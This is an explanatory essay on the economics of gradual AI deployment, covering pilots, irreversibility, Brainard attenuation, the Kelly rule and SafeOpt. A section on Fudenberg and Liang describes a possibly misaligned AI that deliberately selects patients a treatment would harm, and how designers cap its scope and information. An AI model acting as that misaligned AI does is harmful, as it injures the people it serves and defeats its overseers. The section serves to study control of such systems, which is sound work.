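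A partial release doesn't help here. If the developer releases a share *x* now, that share is worth 3*x* and the rest is worth 8(1 − *x*), for a total of 8 − 5*x*. The total falls as *x* rises, so it is best to release nothing now. If the product earned 7 now instead of 1, the total would be 8 + *x*, and it would be best to release everything now. When payoffs are proportional to size and the developer learns by waiting, the best choice is to release everything now or nothing, unless the two are exactly tied.

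A partial release can be best if harm grows faster than the size of the release. If releasing a share *x* of a harmful product loses 30*x*² instead of 30*x*, the total is 8 + *x* − 6*x*², which is highest when the developer releases about 8% now. But if the loss were 30 at any size above zero, even a tiny release would risk the full loss. Uncertainty about how strongly an action works can also favour a smaller action, an effect called attenuation.

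### When the truth comes only through use

Now suppose that the developer can learn only by doing, when people use the product, and that a 5% pilot is enough to show whether it is safe. The pilot earns 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 now. In the later period, the 5% already released is worth 0.05 × 2 = 0.10 on average. The developer releases the other 95% only if the product is safe, which is worth 0.95 × 8 = 7.60. The total is 7.75.

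| Choice now | Truth arrives anyway | Truth arrives only through use |
|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 3 | 3 |
| Release 5% | 7.75 | 7.75 |
| Release nothing | 8 | 2 |

The pilot is worth the same in both columns, but the value of waiting drops from 8 to 2 when nobody learns anything by waiting. The pilot yields 0.25 less than having the same knowledge for free. A 1% pilot that provided the same information would yield only 0.05 less, so the developer should make the pilot as small as it can without losing that information.

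### When better information does not call for more caution

Larry Epstein showed in 1980 that the prospect of learning does not always justify a smaller irreversible step. The effect depends on how much releasing one more unit today changes the value of the later period, for each probability of harm *p* that the developer might come to believe. If a graph of this change against *p* is concave (bends downwards), better information calls for a smaller release today, and if it is convex (bends upwards), for a larger one. If it is neither, the answer depends on the details.

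In the two-period example, when *p* is below 0.25 the developer would release the unit later anyway, so it loses nothing by having released it already. Above 0.25, being stuck with the unit creates a loss of 40*p* − 10. The graph of the resulting change in payoff is flat up to 0.25 and then slopes downwards, so it is concave. At the starting belief of 0.2, the loss is zero. Once the truth is known, the loss is zero with probability 0.8 and 30 with probability 0.2, an average of 6, which is the quasi-option value again.

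A small change can reverse the result. Suppose a regulator imposes a step cap that lets the total released at most double between the two periods, and the probability of harm is 0.3. The later period is then worth 7 − 9 = −2 per unit on average, so a developer that expected no news would release nothing. If the news is coming anyway, each unit released now still loses 1 on average, but it also gives the developer the right to release another unit if the product is safe, which is worth 7. The developer should therefore release half now, for a total value of 3. The prospect of news makes it release more, even though it can't recall anything and could have learned the truth by waiting, because the cap allows a later release only if the developer has already released something.

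Attitudes to risk can also weaken the case for caution. Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich (2000) considered people who consume a harmful product in two periods. The damage depends on their total consumption, and nobody yet knows how severe it will be. People who will know more later can adapt to the danger, so they are safer and have less need to hold back today. But holding back also becomes more rewarding, because they can make better use of any room they have left for later consumption.

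Which effect is larger depends on the utility function *u*, which describes how much people value each level of consumption. Risk aversion is *A* = −*u*″/*u*′, and prudence, which measures how much people save in response to risk, is *P* = −*u*‴/*u*″. Better information later justifies consuming less today only if *P* is at least 2*A*. In the form of utility that economists use most, *A* = *γ*/*c* and *P* = (*γ* + 1)/*c* at consumption *c*, so the condition holds only if *γ* is at most 1. Many economists use values above 1, for which it fails. The condition applies when people can freely adjust their later consumption. If they can't undo earlier choices, they have a separate reason for caution, which works against the effect of better information when *γ* is above 1.

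### Slow adoption across a whole economy

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply this kind of reasoning to AI in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* and conclude that adoption should be gradual, typically starting slowly and then accelerating. Their working paper (2023) describes an economy with many sectors, each using either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, meaning it turns out to have harmful uses in many sectors. If that happens, some of the sectors using it can't switch back. For example, schools may be unable to give up language models even after it becomes clear that the models harm learning. The damage grows with the technology's productivity, because a more capable system does more harm when people misuse it.

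Society learns by waiting. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming, and the rate of learning doesn't depend on how many sectors use the technology. A planner who doesn't mind risk should let a sector adopt when

α*N* − *O* > *μλη* [*O*/(*ρ* − *g*ₒ) + (δ − α)*N*/(*ρ* − *g*ₙ)].

The left side is the sector's gain today. *O* and *N* are the quality of the old and new technologies, and *α* is how well the new one suits the sector. On the right, *μ* is the probability that a disaster is coming, *λ* is the rate at which it arrives if it is coming, and *η* is the probability that the sector gets stuck. The bracket is the loss to a stuck sector over all future years. It depends on the damage *δ*, the discount rate *ρ*, and the growth rates of the old and new technologies, *g*ₒ and *g*ₙ.

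If every sector could switch back, *η* would be zero, and each sector should adopt as soon as the new technology was more productive. All of the recommended delay comes from irreversibility. Each sector's decision is all or nothing, as in the two-period example. Adoption is gradual only because sectors differ in how much damage they could do, and the least dangerous adopt first.

In their numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman set the initial probability of disaster at 20%, the average time until a disaster at 20 years if one is coming, and the chance of getting stuck at one half. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows at 2% a year and the discount rate is 4%. They report that full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%. Their formula also implies when the first sectors should adopt:

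| Growth of the new technology | First sector adopts | Share of sectors after 20 years | Share after 40 years | Last sector adopts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% a year | Year 18 | 3% | 78% | Year 43 |
| 3.8% a year | Year 9 | 5% | 30% | Year 59 |

The faster technology should spread sooner at first, because it quickly becomes much better than the old one. It should then spread more slowly, because its potential damage grows faster and because a short delay gives up little when most of the benefits lie in the future. In the formula, the stuck sector's damage is divided by *ρ* − *g*ₙ, which multiplies it by about 71 when growth is 2.6% and by 500 when growth is 3.8%. The gap is so large partly because 3.8% is very close to the discount rate. The result also requires the damage from a disaster to exceed the benefits of the technology. If it doesn't, faster growth can be a reason for faster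 adoption.

Private firms would adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage, and they may also adopt in the wrong order. For example, a social media company could profit from AI-generated disinformation that is disastrous for democracy, so one of the most dangerous sectors might be among the first to adopt. A separate tax for each sector would solve both problems, but a government would need to know a great deal to set the right taxes. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a simpler rule can still improve on no regulation. It lets sectors with low potential damage adopt freely and bans the technology in the others until a fixed date. This is a temporary level cap on where people use the technology.

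The weak point is the assumption about learning. In the 2.6% case, no sector uses the technology for 18 years, yet society grows steadily more confident that it is safe. Acemoglu and Lensman defend the assumption mostly as a simplification, but also argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology is fully rolled out. This is reasonable when a few sectors are using the technology, but much less so when none are.

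### Learning from use

*How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) assumes the opposite, that people discover harm by using AI, and finds that this generally favours faster adoption. The model in a draft of the article (Gans, 2024) has two periods and a technology whose damage, if it is harmful, exceeds its benefit. If the technology is harmful, the planner's chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of the economy using it, so 30% adoption gives a 30% chance. If no harm appears, the planner becomes more confident that the technology is safe.

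Suppose a reversible technology has a benefit of 1 per period, a 0.3 probability of being harmful, and a damage of 4 if it is. Full adoption loses 0.2 on average in the first period, because 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2. But it also reveals whether the technology is harmful, so the planner can keep it only if it is safe, which is worth 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 in the second period. If the planner doesn't discount the future, the total is 0.5. Adopting at half scale is worth only 0.15, because harm would go unnoticed half the time. Even a fairly pessimistic planner should therefore adopt everywhere at once rather than start small.

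If adoption is irreversible, the planner has a reason to hold back as well as a reason to learn. Suppose that in the earlier two-period example the chance of exposing a harmful product equals the share released. Releasing a share *x* is worth 2 + 7*x* − 6*x*², which peaks at 4.04 when *x* is about 58%. A 5% pilot is worth only 2.34, less than the 3 from releasing everything, because a harmful product would go undetected 95% of the time.

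A developer that could learn nothing would release everything in this example, so the prospect of learning makes it more cautious. If the probability of harm were 0.3, a developer that could learn nothing would release nothing, but one that learns from use should release about 56%. Gans finds the same pattern more generally. He compares first-period adoption with what the planner would choose if no learning were possible:

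| How the planner learns | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| From use | Faster | Slower if optimistic; can be faster if pessimistic |
| In the laboratory, as time passes | No change | Slower if optimistic; no change if pessimistic |

Here an optimist is a planner who would adopt without any further information, and a pessimist is one who would not.

The table largely explains why Gans's advice differs from Acemoglu and Lensman's. When Gans adopts their assumptions that information comes with time and that adoption is hard to reverse, he also finds a reason to delay. So they agree on the logic but disagree about where information on AI's harms comes from and, to some extent, how easily people can stop using AI.

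Whether laboratory tests can reveal a harm before release probably depends on the harm. Gans thinks they work well when a product behaves the same way in the laboratory as in the world, as many drugs and building materials do. They work less well when the harm depends on how people respond. For example, generative AI might discourage students at first by making their work harder to assess, but help them over the longer term by giving them new ways to learn. A short test would find only the first effect. The version of GPT-4o that flattered users too much also fits this view, since OpenAI withdrew it only after release. But a developer can test whether a model knows how to make a dangerous pathogen without giving the public access to the model.

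The value of waiting also depends on whether others wait. A hospital that postpones using a diagnostic model can learn a lot from the hospitals that don't, but if every hospital waits, this source of information disappears. Because organisations that wait often learn from those that don't, waiting can make sense for each one and still leave society as a whole knowing very little.

In the magazine article *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that people can find harms while they can still limit the damage. His formal model doesn't directly support this, because it assumes that the chance of discovery is proportional to scale. Small experiments are a good idea only if the first few users reveal much more about harms than their share of the market would suggest, which they do when faults are common. If a fault affects one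 user in a hundred, independently of the others, a trial with 1,000 users has a more than 99.9% chance of including someone affected, whether the final market is ten thousand people or a billion. For a fault that affects one user in a million, the chance is about 0.1%.

People may also learn little about one technology by using another. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) models two competing technologies, each with an independent chance of being harmful. Suppose that chance is 20% for both. If everyone uses the first and no harm appears, its probability of being harmful falls to zero, but the second's stays at 20%. If each serves half the economy and neither causes visible harm, both probabilities fall to about 11%. Gans also warns that the technology people use first may become hard to replace. American companies built light-water nuclear reactors largely because the navy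 had chosen that design for submarines, even though heavy-water reactors initially had lower running costs and were probably safer.

### Testing and liability

Even if a small trial would benefit society, the developer may not want to run one. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) models a developer that is one person among many and considers only the harm it suffers itself from its AI system. If there are 999 other people and the harm falls equally on everyone, the developer will tolerate 1,000 times as much harm per person as society should. It therefore tests too rarely and is too slow to withdraw harmful systems. In this model any trial, however small, fully reveals the harm, so the best trial is as small as possible, as in the two-period example.

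The developer also chooses how novel to make its system, and a more novel system has more uncertain effects. If nobody can test the system and release is irreversible, a regulator can get the best result by capping novelty. Once testing is possible, a cap is no longer enough, because it gives the developer no reason to run the right tests or to withdraw a system that fails them. Society might even prefer a more novel system than the developer would build, because society would test the system and withdraw it if necessary.

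Guerreiro and colleagues compare several other policies. If a regulator only approves or rejects releases, the developer still builds systems that are too risky. If the developer must pay for all the harm it causes, it makes the right choices on its own, but the damages could exceed what it can pay. If the law limits its payments to its revenue, it still withdraws systems that prove too harmful, because otherwise it would lose all its revenue and suffer its own share of the harm. But it is too willing to skip the trial, because it won't pay in full for the worst outcomes. Combining limited liability with a mandatory trial solves this problem and gives the best result whenever a trial is worthwhile. The only drawback is a delay for systems that were safe enough to release immediately.

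Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles changed their main recommendation in a later version of the paper (2026). In this version, developers are more optimistic than the rest of society, and the regulator can't observe their beliefs. Even unlimited liability then works badly, because a developer that expects no harm doesn't expect to pay damages. The best policy is a trial with a maximum number of users, after which the regulator either approves the system for everyone or orders its withdrawal. The earlier version found that approval isn't enough, but it let the developer choose how novel the system was, and the new version doesn't. A real regulator would probably face both excessive optimism and excessive novelty, and neither version combines them.

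The 2026 version also gives a formula for the size of the trial. The probability of learning something from *n* users is (*n*/*κ*)^*a*, up to a maximum of 1, where *κ* is the number of users that guarantees an answer. Because *a* is below 1, the first users teach the most. The best cap is

*n* = *κ* × (*a*Λ*N*/*κ*)^(1/(1 − *a*)), but no more than *κ*,

where *N* is the population and Λ is the value of the information relative to the expected harm of letting one more person take part. Suppose that a million people might use the system, 100,000 users would guarantee an answer, *a* is 0.5 and Λ is 0.05. The cap is then 6,250 users, with a 25% chance of learning something. If the information were twice as valuable, the cap would be 25,000 users and the chance 50%. A regulator would struggle to estimate these quantities for a real system, but the formula does show that the best cap can be far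 below the size that guarantees an answer. (Koh and Sanguanmoo, in work that Guerreiro and colleagues cite, instead let the limit change over time, which makes it a kind of speed limit.)

According to Guerreiro and colleagues, if a release is irreversible, the regulator should either allow it or forbid it. They represent irreversibility by giving the second period no weight, so learning in the first period has no value. In the two-period example, the developer can't recall the 5% pilot, but the pilot is still worth far more than full release because the developer can decide about the other 95% later. The advice to allow or forbid therefore fits published model weights, where one release gives everyone access, better than it fits a hosted model that the developer can offer to a few customers first.

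### Pilots inside firms

A firm that buys AI has its own reasons to start small, which may have nothing to do with harm to others. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) compares deploying AI now, running a limited pilot, and waiting. Deploying now earns money immediately, but it has a fixed cost that the firm can't recover, and the installed system captures only part of later improvements in AI. If the firm pilots or waits, it sees how far AI has progressed and then deploys only if that would be profitable. A pilot earns nothing by itself, but the firm learns how to use AI, for example by preparing its data and training its staff.

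In Tewari's numerical example, AI quality is 1 today and is expected to reach 1.8. Deployment costs 2, and a firm's later earnings are its capability multiplied by AI quality. A firm that waits has a capability of 0.8, so it will deploy only if quality rises above 2.5. A pilot raises its capability to 1.2, so a quality of about 1.7 is enough. If an installed system captures 20% of future improvements, deploying now is worth −0.098, waiting is worth 0.014 and the pilot is worth 0.117. If the system captures 80%, deploying now is worth 0.358 and becomes the best choice.

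Faster progress can also delay full deployment here, but the firm holds back because its system would soon be out of date, not because of danger, as in Acemoglu and Lensman. If the expected quality rises from 1.8 to 2.4 and an installed system captures 20% of improvements, the value of deploying now rises by only 0.114, while the value of the pilot rises by 0.609. Greater uncertainty about progress also makes pilots and waiting more valuable, since the firm benefits if AI improves a lot and can decline to deploy if it doesn't.

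The numbers are illustrative, and Tewari works for a firm that invests in AI. His model also leaves out the learning that matters most for safety, which is finding out whether the system harms anyone. The firm in the model learns nothing about this from a pilot, and it knows in advance how much capability the pilot will build. A company could follow this advice, run a successful pilot with well-trained staff and easily replaceable software, and then deploy the system widely without having learned anything about its effects on people outside the company.

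## Doing less than the best estimate recommends

In most of these economic models, a pilot is useful because someone learns from it. But when the strength of a step's effect is uncertain, a smaller step can be best even if nobody will learn anything from it. The economist William Brainard made this argument in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy* (1967), and central bankers took it up in the 1990s as a reason to change interest rates cautiously. The Banque de France quotes Jerome Powell, as chair of the US Federal Reserve, making the comparison with medicine: "when unsure of the potency of a medicine, start with a somewhat smaller dose."

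### Brainard's result

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to open extra appointment slots and wants ten extra patients a day. With fewer, doctors sit idle, and with more, patients wait in corridors. The system opens *x* slots, each slot brings in *a* patients, and some patients walk in without an appointment, so the outcome is *ax* plus noise. The hospital doesn't know *a* exactly. Its best estimate is the mean *m*, and the variance is *s*². It wants to hit a target *T*, and it measures its loss by the square of the miss, so missing by four patients is four times as bad as missing by two. If the noise averages zero, has variance *σ*² and is unrelated to *a*, the expected loss is

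(*mx* − *T*)² + *s*²*x*² + *σ*².

The first term is the average miss, squared. The second is the spread that comes from not knowing how well the slots work, and it grows with every slot the system opens. Setting the slope of the loss to zero gives the best action:

*x* = *mT*/(*m*² + *s*²).

If *m* is 1 and *T* is 10, the hospital should open ten slots when it knows the effect exactly, eight when *s* is 0.5 and five when *s* is 1. Martin (1999), in *Caution and gradualism in monetary policy under uncertainty*, writes the same result as a scaling factor. The decision-maker multiplies the action that would be right under certainty by 1/(1 + *v*²), where *v* is *s*/*m*, the uncertainty relative to the average effect.

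| Slots opened | Loss when *s* = 0 | Loss when *s* = 0.5 | Loss when *s* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 25 | 100 |
| 8 | 4 | 20 | 68 |
| 5 | 25 | 31.25 | 50 |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The table leaves out *σ*², which is the same in every cell. Holding back slightly adds little to the loss through the average miss, because the square of a small miss is tiny. When *s* is 0.5, going from ten slots to nine adds 1 to the loss this way but removes 4.75 by reducing the spread. When *s* is 1, opening all ten slots gives the same loss as opening none.

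Uncertainty about the noise alone doesn't change how many slots the hospital should open. Suppose it knows that each slot brings exactly one patient but can't predict the walk-ins. It will miss its target on most days, but the walk-ins add the same amount, *σ*², to its expected loss however many slots it opens. It should therefore open ten slots, as it would if there were no noise. Economists call this certainty equivalence.

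The result depends on the squared loss. If every extra patient were worth the same, only the average effect would matter, and the hospital would have no reason to hold back, just as proportional payoffs made a partial release pointless in the two-period example. Many AI products have no target to overshoot, since their developers would welcome more of the benefit. For those products, attenuation is justified only if harm grows faster than the deployment.

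### When uncertainty calls for doing more

Brainard's formula contains a hidden premise, which is that the decision-maker understands the effects of doing nothing better than the effects of doing anything else. In their model of a central bank, Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver (2019), in *A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy*, explain that uncertainty pulls the bank towards its usual interest rate because it knows most about what that rate does. If the best-understood action is *z* instead of zero, the formula becomes

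*x* = (*mT* + *s*²*z*)/(*m*² + *s*²).

With *m* and *s* both equal to 1, the best action lies halfway between *z* and 10. Suppose the hospital's system has opened fourteen slots a day for years, so the staff know the effects of fourteen but can only guess at the effects of fewer. The formula then gives twelve slots, more than the ten that the best estimate recommends. Being cautious here means staying closer to the familiar level of use, which may be high once people depend on an AI system. Apart from any harm caused by delay, the effects of doing nothing can also be poorly understood, because the rest of the world keeps changing.

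Correlated uncertainties can have a similar effect. Suppose a hospital doesn't know how many computer attacks it will face or how well an AI security tool will work, but has reason to think the tool blocks the largest share of attacks when attacks are most frequent. Using the tool widely can then reduce the spread of outcomes, as insurance does, because the tool helps most in the worst cases. Similarly, Martin describes how a central bank may do best by responding more strongly than it would under certainty if interest rates have their strongest effect when inflation is most persistent. He considers this an optimistic way to run an economy, and he cites studies of the United States and Britain that found little sign of it.

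Shuetrim and Thompson (1999), in *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy*, found an exception in Australia. They estimated a small model of the Australian economy, and allowing for uncertainty about its parameters called for more active policy after most types of shock. They attribute this mainly to uncertainty about how long shocks last. Suppose a problem of size *d* shrinks or grows to *pd* by the next period, and the loss is the square of its size. If *p* is uncertain, the expected loss is *d*² multiplied by the sum of the squared mean and the variance of *p*. For a problem of size 10 and an average *p* of 0.5, the expected loss is 25 if *p* is certain, but 50 if its standard deviation is also 0.5. The loss added by uncertainty grows with the size of the problem left uncorrected, which is a reason to correct more. Shuetrim and Thompson say that their finding is specific to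 their model and the shocks they studied. The mechanism is more general, and it would apply to a developer deciding how quickly to restrict a faulty model when nobody knows whether the harm will fade or spread.

Planning for the worst case can also remove the reason to hold back. Suppose the hospital wants ten more patients and knows only that each slot brings between 0.5 and 1.5. If it opens ten slots, it misses its target by at most five patients in either direction. If it opens eight, it could get only four patients and miss by six. Opening ten keeps the largest possible miss as small as it can be. An official of the Federal Reserve (2024) called Brainard's principle a classic example of the Bayesian approach, which assigns probabilities to the possibilities. If every value in the range is equally likely, Brainard's formula gives about 9.2 slots. But if a slot might drive patients away,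 with an effect anywhere from −0.5 to 2.5 patients, the best worst case comes from opening none.

Worst-case planners sometimes do more than the best estimate recommends. Dupraz and colleagues cite Marc Giannoni, who found that a central bank may respond more aggressively because it fears what will happen to output and inflation if it doesn't. They also cite Gadi Barlevy, who argues that such results come from the particular situations economists have studied and gives examples where worst-case planning favours a weaker response. Whether worst-case planning leads to a stronger or weaker response depends on whether the worst case follows from acting or from failing to act.

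### When holding back defeats itself

Dupraz and colleagues study what happens when people anticipate the decision-maker's action, which they don't in Brainard's model. In the Dupraz model, inflation depends partly on expected inflation, because firms that expect higher prices raise their own.

Suppose everyone foresees a shock that would raise inflation by 1 percentage point, and the central bank, unsure how strongly interest rates work, plans to offset only 80% of any push on inflation. That would leave inflation 0.2 points too high. Firms anticipate this and raise prices by a further 0.2%, so the total push is 1.2 points. Offsetting 80% of this leaves 0.24 points, and firms adjust again. This continues until firms expect inflation to be 0.25 points too high. The total push is then 1.25 points, and 80% of that is 1 point. The bank raises interest rates as much as a bank with no doubts would,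 but inflation is still 0.25 points too high. If it had planned to offset only half, it would have raised rates by the same amount, and inflation would have been a whole point too high.

Attenuation still works against shocks that nobody foresees, because expectations can't adjust in advance. When people learn about a shock gradually, the bank can hold back at first but later has to act in full. Dupraz and colleagues suggest appointing a central banker who worries less about this uncertainty than society does. In the published version, Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver (2023) conclude that a central bank would often do better to commit itself in advance. According to the Banque de France's summary of the research, the model is too simple to show how much harm the under-reaction does in practice.

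This objection probably matters more for correcting AI systems than for launching them. Suppose a developer blocks only 80% of the accounts it suspects of fraud, because it isn't sure how many honest customers it would lose by blocking them all. Fraudsters who expect this may open more accounts, until the developer is blocking as many as it would have if it had blocked every suspected account at the start, with some fraud still remaining. Few people respond this way to a small launch, such as a trial of appointment software.

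### The Kelly rule

Another argument for partial action comes from gambling and doesn't depend on a target. In 1956, John Kelly of Bell Labs worked out how much a gambler should stake if she can bet repeatedly with an advantage. Suppose she has a 60% chance of winning each bet, and a win pays as much as she staked. She gains 20% of her stake on average, so staking everything each time gives her the highest average wealth, but only a 0.6% chance of having any money after ten bets. The Kelly rule instead maximises the long-run growth rate of her wealth, which here means staking 20% of it on each bet.

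In the standard continuous approximation, the growth rate from staking a fraction *f* of her wealth is

*μf* − *σ*²*f*²/2,

where *μ* is the average return on the stake and *σ*² is now its variance. The second term is there because losses and gains multiply. Someone who loses 20% and then gains 20% is 4% poorer than when she started. Growth is highest when *f* = *μ*/*σ*², and staking *c* times that amount keeps a share 2*c* − *c*² of the highest growth rate. Half the best stake therefore keeps three quarters of the growth, and double the best stake leaves none. The exact figures for the 60% bet are close to this. Her wealth grows by about 2.0% per bet if she stakes 20% and by 1.5% if she stakes 10%, but shrinks by about 0.2% if she stakes 40%.

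Many gamblers and investors deliberately stake about half of what the rule recommends, which halves the swings in their wealth but reduces its growth by a quarter. The smaller stake also protects them if they are too optimistic. If the true advantage is half what a gambler thinks, her full stake is double the right amount and earns no growth, while half that stake is exactly right. But uncertainty about the advantage doesn't by itself justify the smaller stake. Average growth depends on *μ* only through its average, so the full stake still gives the fastest average growth to someone who is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate *μ* by the same amount. AI developers may well err on the optimistic side, as Guerreiro and colleagues assume in their later model.

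A deployment resembles one of these bets only if a failure does no damage beyond the part at stake and the developer can bet again. Running an AI system in a tenth of a hospital's wards might qualify if a fault there can't spread, but publishing a model's weights wouldn't. The argument for small stakes is also weaker for society than for a single gambler if many hospitals take independent risks, because their gains and losses partly cancel out and the hospitals that avoid failure can help the rest.

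### An AI that may be misaligned

So far the uncertainty has been about how well an action works. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) considers an AI that may be misaligned. In the paper's model, the AI either fully shares the goals of the person who deploys it or tries to do as much damage as it can, and nobody can tell which. The designer can limit the AI by fixing how many cases in each group receive a treatment and by restricting the information it can use to choose them.

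Suppose a treatment would help 400 of 900 patients and harm the other 500, each by the same amount. Doctors can't tell which patients it would help, so without the AI they treat nobody. Suppose also that the designer is fairly cautious, giving a weight of 5/8 to the worst case and 3/8 to the best.

| Policy | Benefit minus harm, best case | Worst case | Weighted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't use the AI | 0 | 0 | 0 |
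| Full information, treat 400 | +400 | −400 | −100 |
| Full information, treat 200 | +200 | −200 | −50 |
| Limited information, treat 150 | +150 | −50 | +25 |

With full information, an aligned AI could find all 400 patients who would benefit, but a misaligned one could choose 400 who would be worse off. Cutting the number from 400 to 200 halves the possible harm and the possible benefit alike. Fudenberg and Liang prove that this is general. When the AI's information is unrestricted, limits on the number of cases reduce exposure, but each unit of protection costs a unit of potential benefit. (The limit still does some good, because without one a misaligned AI could treat all 500 patients whom the treatment harms.)

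Restricting the AI's information improves the trade-off. In the last row, the designer chooses data that can reveal who is certain to benefit but can never show that a patient's chance of benefiting is below one third. An aligned AI can then pick out 150 patients who are certain to benefit, which leaves the required one third (250) among the other 750. A misaligned AI can do no worse than choose a group in which one third benefit, so it helps 50 people and harms 100. When most patients in a group would benefit, the designer should instead let the AI identify clear cases of harm but not clear cases of success.

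The designer also chooses which groups to leave to the AI. Fudenberg and Liang's example has three age groups, in which the treatment succeeds for different shares of patients. Their formulas give the following limits on how much weight the designer can put on the worst case and still use the AI:

| Age group | Treatment succeeds for | Use the AI if the weight on the worst case is below |
|---|---|---|
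| 18–39 | 4/9 | 0.90 |
| 40–75 | 7/10 | 0.71 |
| Over 75 | 1/10 | 0.56 |

At a weight of 5/8, the designer should use the AI for the two younger groups and ignore it for the oldest. The AI is most useful where the decision is close, because the designer can best limit the damage there. No restriction on information can guarantee a success rate above the group's average. Even under a very strict restriction, a misaligned AI could choose patients over 75 so that about nine in ten of those chosen would be harmed.

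In this model, once the information is fixed, the designer does best either to use the AI in a group as fully as that information justifies or to ignore it, rather than to use it a little less in every group. Each group's possible results lie on a straight line, so one end is best except in a tie. Brainard's squared loss instead produces a curve whose best point is somewhere in the middle. As caution increases, the designer gradually restricts the information further before ignoring the AI in a group entirely.

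*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) also favours delegating selectively. It concludes that delegating particular types of problem can be rational even when an AI is only moderately aligned, if the AI is accurate enough or can do enough things that people can't. Delegating every problem requires near-perfect alignment when the AI's values differ from those of the people it serves.

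Fudenberg and Liang leave open what happens if an AI is only partly misaligned, which might turn their straight lines into curves and make intermediate use attractive. They also consider only a single decision, so the designer can't learn from early results whether to trust the AI. In practice, restricting the information may be the harder problem, because a hospital can count how many patients it treats but may not know what a capable model could infer from a doctor's notes.

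### What half a deployment could mean

Suppose an AI system recommends changes to the doses of 1,000 patients. The benefit is proportional to the size of the change, but the harm from a mistaken recommendation grows with the square of that size. "Half a deployment" could mean making half of each recommended change, which would keep half the benefit and a quarter of the harm. It could also mean making the full changes for 500 patients chosen at random, which would keep half of both. Or the hospital could choose the 500 patients for whom the system is most reliable, which might keep most of the benefit with much less harm. Brainard's argument supports making smaller changes, while Fudenberg and Liang's supports choosing patients by reliability.

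The economist Charles Manski finds that if the overall benefit of a new treatment is proportional to the number of people who receive it, a planner who assigns probabilities should generally treat everyone or nobody. A planner who uses minimax regret may treat only some people, because that rule minimizes regret in the worst case, where regret is how far a choice falls short of the best one. Suppose a new system will either gain 6 units for each person or lose 2. Giving it to everyone risks a regret of 2 per person, and giving it to nobody risks 6. Giving it to 75% of people limits the average regret to 1.5 per person in either case, and no other share has a lower maximum.

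In *Adaptive partial policy innovation* (2008), Manski finds that this rule recommends a fraction whenever the best policy is unclear, unless there are large fixed costs or moral objections, such as to treating similar people differently. But the rule ignores probabilities, so it would recommend 75% in this example even if experts thought the system would almost certainly fail.

Some decisions can't be divided in these ways. A bank can't half-approve a loan, although it can let an AI decide only the smaller ones. Permissions don't divide neatly either. Suppose an AI agent can read medical records, send emails, book rooms and order supplies. Taking away room booking and ordering would halve its permissions but leave it just as able to leak a patient's history. Taking away only email would remove the most direct way to leak it.

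## Staying within tested regions

Choosing the size of a step requires estimating its effects, and estimates are most reliable near conditions someone has already tried. A tested region is the range of conditions and capability in which people have seen a system behave acceptably. The conditions can include the kinds of user, the tasks, the permissions, and how long the system runs without supervision. A developer that stays within this region makes only decisions for which it has direct evidence, whatever their size.

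### Interpolation and extrapolation

Suppose a hospital has tested an AI dosing system on patients aged 20 to 70. The hospital is interpolating if it uses the system for a 45-year-old, because it has results from both younger and older patients. Using the system for a six-year-old would be extrapolating, and the adult results may be a poor guide. Medical researchers raise the dose of a new drug gradually because they face the same problem.

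Interpolation also assumes that the system's behaviour changes smoothly between tested points. A dosing system that works for patients who weigh 60 kg or 80 kg could still contain an error that affects only those who weigh exactly 70 kg.

A tested region can also have gaps. Suppose the right dose depends on twenty yes-or-no facts about a patient, such as whether she is pregnant or has kidney disease. These facts have more than a million combinations, so a trial can include hundreds of patients with each condition and still miss nearly all of the combinations. The problem is worse for a language model, since almost every long prompt is new in some respect. Whether a new prompt lies inside the tested region depends on which differences affect the model's behaviour, and developers often don't know which ones do. Tests of one model may also reveal little about a more capable successor if behaviour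 changes suddenly as capability rises.

### Enlarging a safe set with SafeOpt

Yanan Sui and colleagues published an algorithm called SafeOpt in 2015. It searches for the best setting of a machine while trying to avoid ever testing an unsafe one. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) applies it to the flight controllers of small four-rotor aircraft, which can crash if the settings are bad. The algorithm works as follows:

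1. Engineers choose the lowest acceptable performance and supply at least one setting that they already know is safe.
2. The algorithm fits a statistical model, called a Gaussian process, to the measurements so far. The model gives a likely performance for every setting, with a margin of error that is narrow near measured settings and wide far from them.
3. The algorithm counts a setting as safe if even the bottom of its margin is acceptable.
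4. Among the safe settings, it picks out those that might be the best and those that might show further settings to be safe.
5. It tries the most uncertain of these, adds the result to the data and returns to step 2.

The method assumes that performance changes smoothly, which Sui's original version expresses as a limit on how fast it can change. Suppose the lowest acceptable score is 60, a setting of 10 scores 80, measurements are accurate to within 2 points, and moving the setting by one unit changes the score by at most 5. The true score at 10 is then at least 78, which is 18 above the minimum, so every setting from 10 to 13.6 must be safe. If the engineers try 13 and it scores 75, the safe set extends to 15.6. If 15 then scores 68, it extends to 16.2. The permitted steps shrink as the safety margin shrinks, whereas an ordinary step cap stays the same.

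If performance can change faster than the engineers assumed, the guarantee fails. For example, the score might stay near 80 up to a setting of 12 and then fall by 25 per unit, so the "safe" test at 13 would score only 55. Measurements at settings up to 12 would not reveal the drop. The engineers could assume a limit of 20 points per unit instead of 5, but that would cut their largest first step from 3.6 units to 0.9. SafeOpt also can't cross a wide range of unsafe settings, so it will never find the best settings if they lie beyond one.

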